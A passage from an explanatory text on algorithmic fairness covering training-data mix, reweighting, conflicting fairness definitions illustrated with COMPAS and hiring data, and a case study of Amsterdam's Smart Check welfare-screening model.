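where ε is the largest total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings among people with the same true outcome. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. If ε is 0.03 and the models' overall accuracies differ by 0.2 percentage points, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most 6.2 points. The theorem works in one direction only. A large distance allows a large effect but does not guarantee one.

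The distance is also hard to measure. The researchers compared the embeddings one number at a time and averaged the results. Two groups can match on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine, as with the blue men and green women in an earlier section. The estimate can be too low, so putting it into the formula does not give a real guarantee. With small samples it can also be too high, because chance differences inflate it. On the skin images, even random groups had distances above 0.25, so the bound exceeded 50 points and was useless. An auditor should always measure the distance between random groups of the same size for comparison.

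The distance was better at ranking attributes. On the three real datasets, its correlation with sensitivity to the mix ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch. They also trained an X-ray model with a penalty for representing groups differently. The distance fell by 13% and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero, as the hypothesis predicts. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a worse model may have had less to gain from any mix.

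The most practical test used two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both, the embeddings differed most by imaging attributes such as the angle of view, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers predicted that balancing the imaging attributes would help most when they adapted the models to a new task. Doing so raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital with an existing model could run the same check on images it already has before paying for new ones.

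All these experiments had yes-or-no outcomes and divided people into two groups at a time, such as white and non-white. A low sensitivity for that division may not hold for a smaller group, such as Bangladeshi patients. The experiments also reallocated a fixed number of places between groups, but developers often want to know what happens when the dataset grows. The method does not identify the best mix. The researchers warn that organisations could misuse the method to avoid investing in data on marginalised people.

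### Representative data can make a gap wider

The Framingham Heart Study is an example of a dataset that needed more people from some groups. It began in 1948 with participants who were nearly all white, and its formula for predicting heart disease was inaccurate for other populations. When researchers kept the same risk factors but estimated their weights from racially diverse groups, the predictions were about equally good across races.

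*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) describes that history, but in its own experiments on six datasets, bringing a training set's demographic shares closer to those of a target population rarely made the resulting models fairer and often made them less fair. Sampling methods designed to equalise performance often selected extra members of the majority group.

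Their explanation is that some groups are harder to learn about. In a simple model with one feature and a separate cut-off for each group, the expected gap between groups A and B is

√(2/π) × (σ_A/√n_A − σ_B/√n_B)

where σ is now the amount of noise in a group's labels. The gap is zero when n_A/n_B = σ_A²/σ_B², whatever the groups' shares of the population.

Suppose A and B are each half of the population, A's labels are twice as noisy, and a dataset has 800 people from A and 200 from B. The gap is zero, because 2/√800 = 1/√200. Making the dataset representative, with 500 people from each group, creates a gap of 0.036 to A's disadvantage. If A's labels were ten times as noisy, equal performance would require 100 examples from A for every one from B, which may be impossible to collect. The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size, because it measures how far each learned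 cut-off is from the true one, not the error rate, and assumes that enough data can bring that distance arbitrarily close to zero.

In intensive care records, age was the only attribute for which some mix gave both groups the same AUC. For ethnicity and sex, the model did better on the same group at every mix. Where the extra patients came from also mattered. When Borza and colleagues drew patients at random from all the hospitals, increasing a group's share helped that group or did it no harm. When they had to choose whole hospitals to sample from, raising one group's share above its level in the test data made results worse for everyone. This may be because the hospitals with many patients from that group also differed from the others in other ways. A developer who plans to fill a gap from one or two sites should first check for such differences.

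On census data, the share of women in the training set had little effect on the gap between the sexes unless it was close to 0% or 100%. A more flexible model, with more and deeper decision trees, found more equal shares of high-earning men and women, and was usually more accurate too. This suggests the original model was too simple to fit both groups, which more examples would not have fixed.

### Collecting, resampling, reweighting and worst-group training

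A developer can change the mix without collecting anything, or leave the data alone and change what training aims for.

| Method | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Adds people the model has not seen | The new data may have the same bad labels or come from an unusual source |
| Resampling | Drops examples from one group or repeats examples from another | Dropping loses information, and repeating adds none |
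| Reweighting | Makes each example from a scarce group count for more | A handful of people can sway the whole model |
| Worst-group training | Minimises the highest group error instead of the average | It may sacrifice other groups to an error that no model can reduce |

Reweighting usually multiplies each example's loss by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the training set. If a group is 10% of the population but has only 10 of 1,000 training examples, each of the ten counts ten times. This corrects the average loss, but the training set still contains only ten people from the group. An estimate of the group's loss from ten people has a standard error about three times as large as one from 100. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that a different mix with different weights can estimate the same quantity with less random error, unless the weights already suit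 how much losses vary within each group.

In their experiments, reweighting had little effect on models that predicted incomes and course certificates, and it increased the error on book reviews. Worst-group training reduced group errors more than resampling did on the two image datasets, and sometimes also reduced the average error. Both approaches helped most when one group was nearly absent. Neither helped as much as a well-chosen training set, and their advantage shrank as the mix improved. They are therefore most useful when a developer cannot collect more data, or as a first attempt, as when Amsterdam reweighted the training data for its welfare screening model.

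Worst-group training can keep focusing on a group whose error it cannot reduce. Suppose group B's error cannot go below 15% with the available features, while group A's is 7%. Training will keep concentrating on B even after B's error reaches 15%, and may let A's error rise towards 15%. That would close the gap without making anyone in B better off. One of Aslam and colleagues' repairs for face photographs had a milder version of this problem.

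The standard version, GroupDRO, also needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, describe alternatives that do not, such as ARL, which gives more weight to examples the model predicts badly. A wrongly labelled example also looks badly predicted, so ARL may push the model to learn labelling errors. Liu and colleagues also point out that a low error for the worst-off group does not imply demographic parity or equalised odds.

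All of these methods require access to training. Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that an organisation that buys predictions from a vendor usually lacks this access and can only adjust how it uses the scores.

### Equal callback rates in hiring data

A common form of resampling equalises the groups' base rates. For example, if employers called back a smaller share of older applicants, the developer deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Fairness* on data unusually well suited to the test.

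The data came from an experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. They made the applicants comparable except for age, so without discrimination the callback rates should have been about equal. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged around 30 and 14% of those around 50 or 65.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks and had each model select the top 16% of applicants. They then compared false positive rates, the share of applicants without a callback whom the model selected. Without correction, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had a rate 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants. After the resampling, the rate was 3.1 points higher for older applicants, so the model appeared to have gone from being biased against them to slightly favouring them.

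That test treated the employers' decisions as correct, so Sariola and colleagues repaired the test labels. They used a second model to estimate how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. Measured against the repaired labels, the resampled random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5.

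Deleting rejected older applicants raised the callback rate but didn't change which applicants the employers preferred, so the models could still learn to pass over well-qualified older applicants. Suresh and Guttag's hiring example has the same fault.

Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about one point. When Sariola and colleagues changed the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers liked, the ordinary test became even more misleading. On that test, the resampled neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points, but when measured against the repaired labels, it favoured younger ones by 27.

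The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. Nobody knows which applicants would have got a callback from an unbiased employer, so the repaired labels depend on a model's estimates. The repair rule, as printed, also gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age made the least difference, which seems to be the opposite of its purpose. If the experiments followed that rule, the repaired labels may be wrong for many individuals. The models were also weak, with an AUC under 0.6. Most employers have no such experiment to draw on, and in an ordinary pool of applicants, age groups may differ in qualifications, so equal callback rates are not necessarily the right target.

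### The burden on the people who supply the data

Collecting more data from a small group also makes each member more likely to have to hand over their records. In the first example, group B was 10% of the population and needed to supply 25% of the training set. If the population is 10,000 people and the dataset has 1,000, the developer must recruit 250 of the 1,000 people in B but only 750 of the 9,000 in A. A member of B is then three times as likely as a member of A to have to hand over their records. With an even split, they are nine times as likely.

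Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can subject people to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. The risk is greatest when the group already has reason to distrust the organisation, or when the system may be used against its members, such as face recognition for the police. People may reasonably refuse to take part, and a developer who then takes their photographs from the web still lacks their consent.

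Being left out of a dataset also burdens people, as the Framingham formula shows, and Borza and colleagues note that unrepresentative medical datasets can undermine trust in research. A developer who first varies the mix within the existing data can avoid asking people for records that would probably not help them.

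## Choosing between fairness definitions that conflict

Even with correct labels, plenty of data and a good model, error rates may differ between groups. When the groups' base rates differ, some of the error rates mathematically cannot be equal across groups at the same time, so somebody has to decide which ones matter most.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Take a group of n people with a base rate of p. If the false negative rate is FNR, the system correctly flags np × (1 − FNR) people. If the false positive rate is FPR, it wrongly flags n(1 − p) × FPR people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Therefore

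n(1 − p) × FPR = np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by n(1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the system has a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups.

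| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags (one for every four correct ones) | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A developer could cut A's wrong flags to 25, which would bring its false positive rate down to 5%. But A's PPV would then be 94% while B's stayed at 80%. All three rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no false positives at all. (A system that flags nobody also has equal error rates, but it has no PPV to compare.)

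Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a matching theorem for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered a score that is calibrated in each group. They also required people with the outcome to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and people without it to have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to

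x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

With base rates of 50% and 20%, x must equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The fairness definitions therefore conflict unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, as *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) explains.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers appeared during an argument about COMPAS that Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both statements can be true, because if two groups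 reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be calibrated in each group and also have equal error rates.

The identity doesn't justify every gap in false positive rates, though, because the gap also depends on the false negative rates. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and both groups have a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%. The false positive rates are then 40% and 27%, a ratio of 1.5. If the system instead misses 30% of reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, with the same PPV, the false positive rates become 47% and 22%, a ratio of 2.1. COMPAS had a difference of this kind. White defendants were more likely than Black defendants to get a low-risk label and then reoffend, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak note in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). Base rates alone may therefore not explain the whole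 gap that ProPublica found.

### A conflict in the world or in the records

The p in the identity comes from the dataset, so bad records can make fairness definitions appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and the system correctly flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 60 other people. Every rate is then the same for both groups. But suppose the police catch all the reoffenders in group A and only a random half of those in group B. In the records, B's PPV is 40% instead of 80%, and its false positive rate is 21% instead of 9%. An auditor who trusted the records would conclude that the definitions conflict, although the groups differ only in how many reoffenders the police catch.

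The records can also hide a conflict. In this example, each group again has 1,000 people, but the police miss a random half of the reoffenders in group A and none in group B.

| | A in the records | A in reality | B in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 320 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% | 30% |
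| Positive predictive value | 40% | 80% | 40% |

The system passes every test on paper, but people in B who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Finally, missing outcomes can make a real conflict look worse than it is. If the true base rates are 30% and 20%, a model with the same PPV and false negative rate in both groups must have a false positive rate 1.7 times as high in the first group. If the records omit half of the second group's positive outcomes, that group's base rate appears to be 10%, and the ratio appears to be 3.9.

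An auditor can tell these cases apart by checking a random sample of each group, the usual remedy for selective labels. If the difference in base rates disappears, the solution is to repair the labels. In the hiring experiment that Sariola and colleagues used, for instance, the difference in callback rates came from the employers rather than the applicants.

If the difference remains, it exists in the world and causes the conflict. It may still be unjust, as when a group has more lung disease because its housing is damp. Bargh and colleagues suggest removing such differences by addressing their causes, which would also remove the conflict. But an operator who has to make decisions next month still needs to choose a fairness criterion.

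### Parity against equalised odds

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too, and Bargh and colleagues show why with a graph. If q is the share of a group that the system selects, then

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR is the true positive rate, or 1 − FNR. On a graph with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side, all the combinations that give the same q lie on a straight line with a slope of 1 − 1/p. Two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, and the lines cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q. At that point the system selects people with the outcome no more often than people without it, so it does no better than drawing lots.

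Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants who seem likely to repay. The base rate, the share who repay, is 33% among experienced workers and 10% among young ones. Each cell lists experienced workers first, then young ones.

| | Share selected | Selected among those who would repay | Selected among those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
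| Equal error rates | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Parity, with equal false negative rates | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |
| Parity, with equal false positive rates | 35%, 35% | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% |

This matters for audits without outcome data, such as the audit of the Dutch student-grant rule. Comparing groups' selection rates is not enough to tell whether their error rates differ. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre point out that a Dutch human-rights framework for assessing profiling recommends this comparison without mentioning error rates.

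Smola and Smola calculate how much unfairness a useful system must permit. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least

|p_A − p_B| × |TPR − FPR|

in each group. In the bank's second row, this is 23.3 points × 0.4 = 9.3 points, exactly the gap in selection rates. The system couldn't be any fairer by this measure without becoming less informative.

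Calibration and parity also conflict. A calibrated score averages 33% for one group and 10% for the other, so the groups cannot have the same distribution of scores.

### Why passing a list of tests is not enough

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify that a system is fair. Many criteria compare an average between two groups, such as the average score or the share above a threshold. Two groups can match on any finite list of averages and still differ on another one. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average scores match, but a threshold of 0.7 flags nobody in A and half of B. An auditor can add that threshold to the list, but some other pair of groups will match on every average in the longer list and differ on one outside it.

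The theorem holds even when base rates are equal. However, a system may violate only a criterion nobody has reason to care about, and the largest difference that could remain shrinks as an auditor adds well-chosen criteria. On COMPAS data, that difference was too small to measure after only two of the best criteria. Testing is therefore still useful, although the theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness.

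*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) derives limits that apply even to a single fairness criterion. The limits come from the task, the learning process and the type of model, which roughly match the noise, variance and bias that an auditor looks for when tracing the cause of a gap. If no rule can bring one group's error below a certain floor, requiring equal error rates keeps every other group's error at or above that floor too. Worst-group training carries the same risk. The floor can come from the task itself or from a type of model that cannot fit the group any better.

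Than's argument that learning from finite samples creates disparity, even when the data is clean and a perfect rule exists, is less convincing. The theorem shows only that, in the worst case, the expected ratio between the groups' errors is at least a quarter. Equal errors would satisfy that bound, because their ratio is 1.

Better predictions do make the conflict smaller. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. They prove that

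miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

Miscalibration is a weighted average of the gaps in outcomes between members of groups A and B with the same score. Imbalance is a weighted average of the gaps in scores between members with the same outcome. Suppose the groups are the same size, 50% of A and 20% of B have the outcome, and the score is calibrated in each group with an overall mean squared error of 0.2. If the gap in average scores is the same for both outcomes, people in A must score about 0.29 higher on average than people in B with the same outcome. Halving the mean squared error halves this gap to about 0.15.

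A fairness method that leaves the error unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. On COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods that reduced one kind tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew because the predictions got worse. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in this total, so it can be small even when two gaps are large.

This form of the identity covers only yes-or-no outcomes. For quantities such as cost or length of stay, Elzayn and Goldin construct a case where an imperfect prediction satisfies both criteria even though the groups' averages differ.

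### How often approximate fairness is possible

Few operators need rates that match to the decimal point. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, ask what happens if gaps of a few points are acceptable. With a tolerance of t and a base-rate gap of d, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that can keep both error rates and accuracy within tolerance is

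4t/d − 4t²/d²

For a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, this is 75%. When they replaced accuracy with PPV, they found no simple formula, but a computer search still found many solutions as long as the base-rate gap was below 20 points.

By the identity, if two groups have base rates of 40% and 30%, and both have a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, their false positive rates are 13.3% and 8.6%. The gap of 4.8 points is within tolerance without any adjustment. But people in the first group are still more than one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged, so a tolerance set in percentage points can permit a large ratio between groups when flags are rare.

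Bell and colleagues then looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets. For employment in New York, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50% across racial groups, they found one for every number of people selected. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones, or for the Ukrainian-language exam, where they were 11% for boys and 4% for girls. The identity depends on the odds, p/(1 − p), which are 2.7 times as high for boys as for girls even though the base rates differ by only 6 points.

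Their search had access to people's true outcomes. It shows that a fair selection exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may be unable to find it. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) offer more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of trained models and reduced gaps in parity, equalised odds and PPV together, with little loss of performance.

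A system can also satisfy some combinations of fairness criteria exactly. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined six common criteria and found 12 combinations that a system can satisfy, but not if any of the other criteria is added. None of the 12 contains more than three criteria. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPV can hold together when people change their behaviour in response to the rule, because base rates are then no longer fixed.

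An operator should therefore check whether a conflict is large before giving up on any criterion. There are four main ways to settle a large conflict.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

The simplest option is to use one threshold for everyone. If a score is calibrated in each group, two people with the same score have the same risk, and one threshold treats them alike. The system should flag anyone whose risk exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. No other rule based on the same scores has a lower expected harm. But innocent people in the group with the higher base rate will often be flagged at a higher rate than innocent people in other groups, and they may reasonably ask why they should suffer for what others in their group do.

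Some operators put calibration first and set the decision threshold separately. If a score of 0.3 means a risk of 20% in one group and 40% in another, decisions based on it are less justified for one of them. Elzayn and Goldin add that anyone who uses such a score has an incentive to treat people differently by group to correct for the difference. Multicalibration extends the calibration requirement to many overlapping groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* cites a proof by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that, under certain conditions, calibrated scores are compatible with equal error rates in the decisions.

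Separate thresholds for each group can equalise error rates without retraining. The case for doing this is that people who are alike in the respect that matters, such as not reoffending, should face the same chance of a wrongful flag. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each person's risk with a model that was not trained on that person.
2. For each group, allow the system to draw its threshold at random from several candidates. The group's error rates are then weighted averages of the rates at each candidate.
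3. Have a solver choose the weights that give the most accurate decisions within the permitted gaps.

The operator has to know everyone's group and use it in the decision, which discrimination law may forbid. Random thresholds are also hard to defend to a person who is assigned the stricter one.

The last approach is to choose the system that gives the worst-off group the best result. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of ill patients belong to group A and that three systems miss the following shares of ill patients.

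| | Missed in A | Missed in B | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| System 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| System 3 | 25% | 32% | 26% |

System 1 has the lowest overall error rate, System 2 has the smallest gap between groups, and System 3 is best for the worst-off group. A rule of choosing the system that is best for the worst-off group never ranks System 2 above System 1, and a sensible tie-break (choose whichever is better for everyone else) would put System 1 ahead. The rule can still lead to a large loss for A in exchange for a tiny gain for B. If the worst-off group is small, chance may decide which system looks best for it. The operator must also define "worst-off", because the group with the most errors is not always the one least able to bear them.

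### Levelling down

System 2 is an example of levelling down, which means making groups equal by making one worse off without helping another. Separate thresholds can have the same effect. Suppose a diagnostic model has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups but catches 80% of ill patients in A and only 60% in B, because B's patients are harder to diagnose. To equalise the detection rates, the hospital could ignore the score for a random third of A's patients and flag a random 20% of them instead. A's detection rate would fall to 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%, so more of A's ill patients would go untreated, with no benefit to B's patients.

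Smola and Smola found this pattern in real data. They randomly split each of three datasets ten times and computed the best decisions with exactly equal error rates. In all 30 cases, the group that was harder to predict did as well as it could under any threshold rule. When they allowed larger gaps in error rates, only the group that was easier to predict improved, so in these datasets exact equality reduced accuracy for that group without improving it for the other.

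Some people accept this loss because they value equal treatment for its own sake, or because a visible gap would destroy trust in the system. This position is easier to defend for police checks, where a gap can stigmatise a whole group, than for cancer diagnosis. In medicine, it makes more sense to collect better data or features for B and leave A's results unchanged.

### Post-processing in eight evaluations

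Narla tested how well group thresholds work across criminal justice, incomes, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health, education and a benchmark collection. All eight evaluations used ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source package Fairlearn, with two or three models each. The demographic parity setting reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap started below 5 points.

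When the tool failed to narrow a large gap, the cause was usually how Narla measured the gap. The COMPAS test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, yet the gap between the most and least favoured groups depended on them. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the tool narrowed the gap for all six models in the criminal-justice and income evaluations. The remaining failure involved a random forest that predicted pupils' results. The tool had chosen its thresholds on data that the forest had almost memorised, and the gap grew from 24 points to 36. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the gap fell to 1 point.

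There is less evidence about small gaps. All four cases come from two lending datasets, and the three increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. Two of the eight evaluations also used the same law-school data. Still, measuring the gap first takes little effort, and an operator with a gap of 1 point has little to gain from the tool.

The consumer loans show why a fairness ratio should be reported with the underlying rates. One model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would have turned away far more people at every income level.

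The parity requirement may not have caused all of that increase. Narla's baseline models used the standard threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight and so tends to raise the number of predicted defaults. A better test would compare the result with thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy without the parity requirement. The same problem affects the losses in accuracy in the benchmark evaluation, which ranged from 1 to 16 percentage points for the three models.

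### From the decision to a criterion

If the recorded outcomes are unreliable in any group, error rates, positive predictive value and calibration can all be misleading. The operator should check a random sample of the outcomes or repair the labels, and can compare selection rates in the meantime.

**What does a flag do to people, and which mistake hurts them?** The answer usually points to one rate:

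| Decision | The mistake to avoid | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating benefit claims | Investigating honest people | False positive rates |
| Screening for cancer | Missing ill people | False negative rates |
| Offering tutoring to pupils at risk of failing | Passing over pupils who need it | False negative rates, then selection rates |
| Giving a patient a risk estimate | The same number meaning different risks | Calibration |
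| Shortlisting applicants with a model of past hiring | Repeating old discrimination | Selection rates, until someone repairs the labels |

Amsterdam had to choose between conflicting fairness definitions for its welfare screening model. Some decisions need to meet two fairness criteria at once. Bell and colleagues describe a school that wants to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils for tutoring without unfairly passing over those who badly need it. It is often possible to meet both aims.

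If the operator may not use group membership in the decision, it cannot set a separate threshold for each group. It can only improve the data, the features or the model, or move the single threshold.

When an operator changes a system to close a gap between groups, it should compare each group's results before and after the change, in numbers of people. If the change makes one group worse off and no group better off, the operator needs a reason that it could give to the people made worse off.

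## Amsterdam's welfare screening model from training data to pilot

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. The city tested it for bias before using it, tried to reduce the bias it found, tested the model again on live applications and then abandoned it. The city also let journalists examine the results, and they published their findings in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

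Smart Check was meant to take over a caseworker's first decision, whether an application needed a closer look. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, a second officer investigated, and a third employee made the decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments could be delayed in the meantime.

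### Learning from past investigations

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including applicants' assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It dropped some of these variables after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients.

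More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. A model trained on such data will score ordinary applicants too high. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If half the training cases but only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, and both kinds of application otherwise looked the same as in training, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a risk of only about 9% in real use.

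The training data also had selective labels, because it covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate. The city admitted that the labels were also open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn caseworkers' biases, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

### The first model's errors

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model. The last two rows are derived from the others.

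| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate (derived) | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate (derived) | 56% | 41% |

The share of a group who were not worth investigating is the wrongly flagged share of the group divided by the false positive rate. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 / 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate, the share who were worth investigating, is 47%. The model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants in total, so it correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88%. That is 44% of those worth investigating, so the model missed the other 56%.

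The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four published measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Even if the model had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70.

Those base rates may not reflect any real difference between the groups. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 applicants in each group are worth investigating, and caseworkers investigate 50 of those 60. They also wrongly investigate 56 Dutch applicants but only 33 non-Dutch ones. The base rates in the records would then be 50/106 = 47% for Dutch applicants and 50/83 = 60% for non-Dutch applicants, although the true rate is 6% in both groups. This is only an illustration, but when the city checked its own staff, it did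 find that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model's bias against non-Dutch applicants could therefore come partly from the caseworkers' bias against Dutch ones.

The table's figures probably come from past investigations held back for testing, because its base rates of 47% and 60% look much more like the training data than like ordinary applications. This is not entirely clear, though, because the city later ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in its pre-pilot, and found non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The table gives nearly the same ratio (17.68 / 13.70 = 1.29).

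The article gives percentages, and the counts are in an online repository. The percentages alone set a minimum size for each group, because all four must come from whole numbers of people. If they were rounded correctly, there were at least 345 non-Dutch people (183 flagged, 61 of them wrongly) and 1,599 Dutch people (553 flagged, 219 of them wrongly). At those sizes, the gap in false positive rates is 18 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 27), and the gap in the share of the whole group wrongly flagged is 4 points (95% interval −0.4 to 8.3). The model's bias is therefore clear in the false positive rate but uncertain in the share wrongly flagged, which is the measure the city had chosen.

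### Why the city compared the share wrongly flagged

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) advises comparing false positives across groups when a system's decision can hurt people. It gives three ways to measure them: as a share of everyone in the group, of those flagged, or of those who should not have been flagged. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the second, the share of flags that are wrong, as too focused on the model's efficiency.

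The chosen measure has a practical advantage over the false positive rate, which requires knowing the truth about people the model had not flagged. The city could calculate the chosen measure from only the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group.

However, equalising this measure does not give innocent people in each group the same chance of being flagged. If 14% of all applicants in each group were wrongly flagged, the base rates in the table would imply false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch rate is higher because that group has more recorded wrongdoing, so the wrong flags fall on a smaller proportion of innocent people.

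Biased labels can also hide a gap in error rates between groups. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 177. If caseworkers had mistakenly confirmed 40 of those flags, the recorded figure would have dropped to 137, the same as for Dutch applicants. The handbook's decision tree includes a question about whether the labels can be trusted, and it directs users away from error rates if they can't. But the handbook also says that most datasets' labels are trustworthy, which is a surprising assumption because Amsterdam knew its own labels were subjective.

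The handbook's formula for equalised odds is wrong, and other auditors should avoid copying it. It divides true positives by all positive predictions, which gives the positive predictive value. A system can have the same positive predictive value in every group and still have very different error rates across groups.

### Reweighting by nationality and label

In the pre-pilot, experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

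The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among people labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. A common way to set such weights is to divide the share of all cases that have a label by the share of the group's cases that have it. With 800 Western cases at a base rate of 47% and 200 non-Western cases at 60% (invented figures), the weights are:

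| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.06 | 0.95 |
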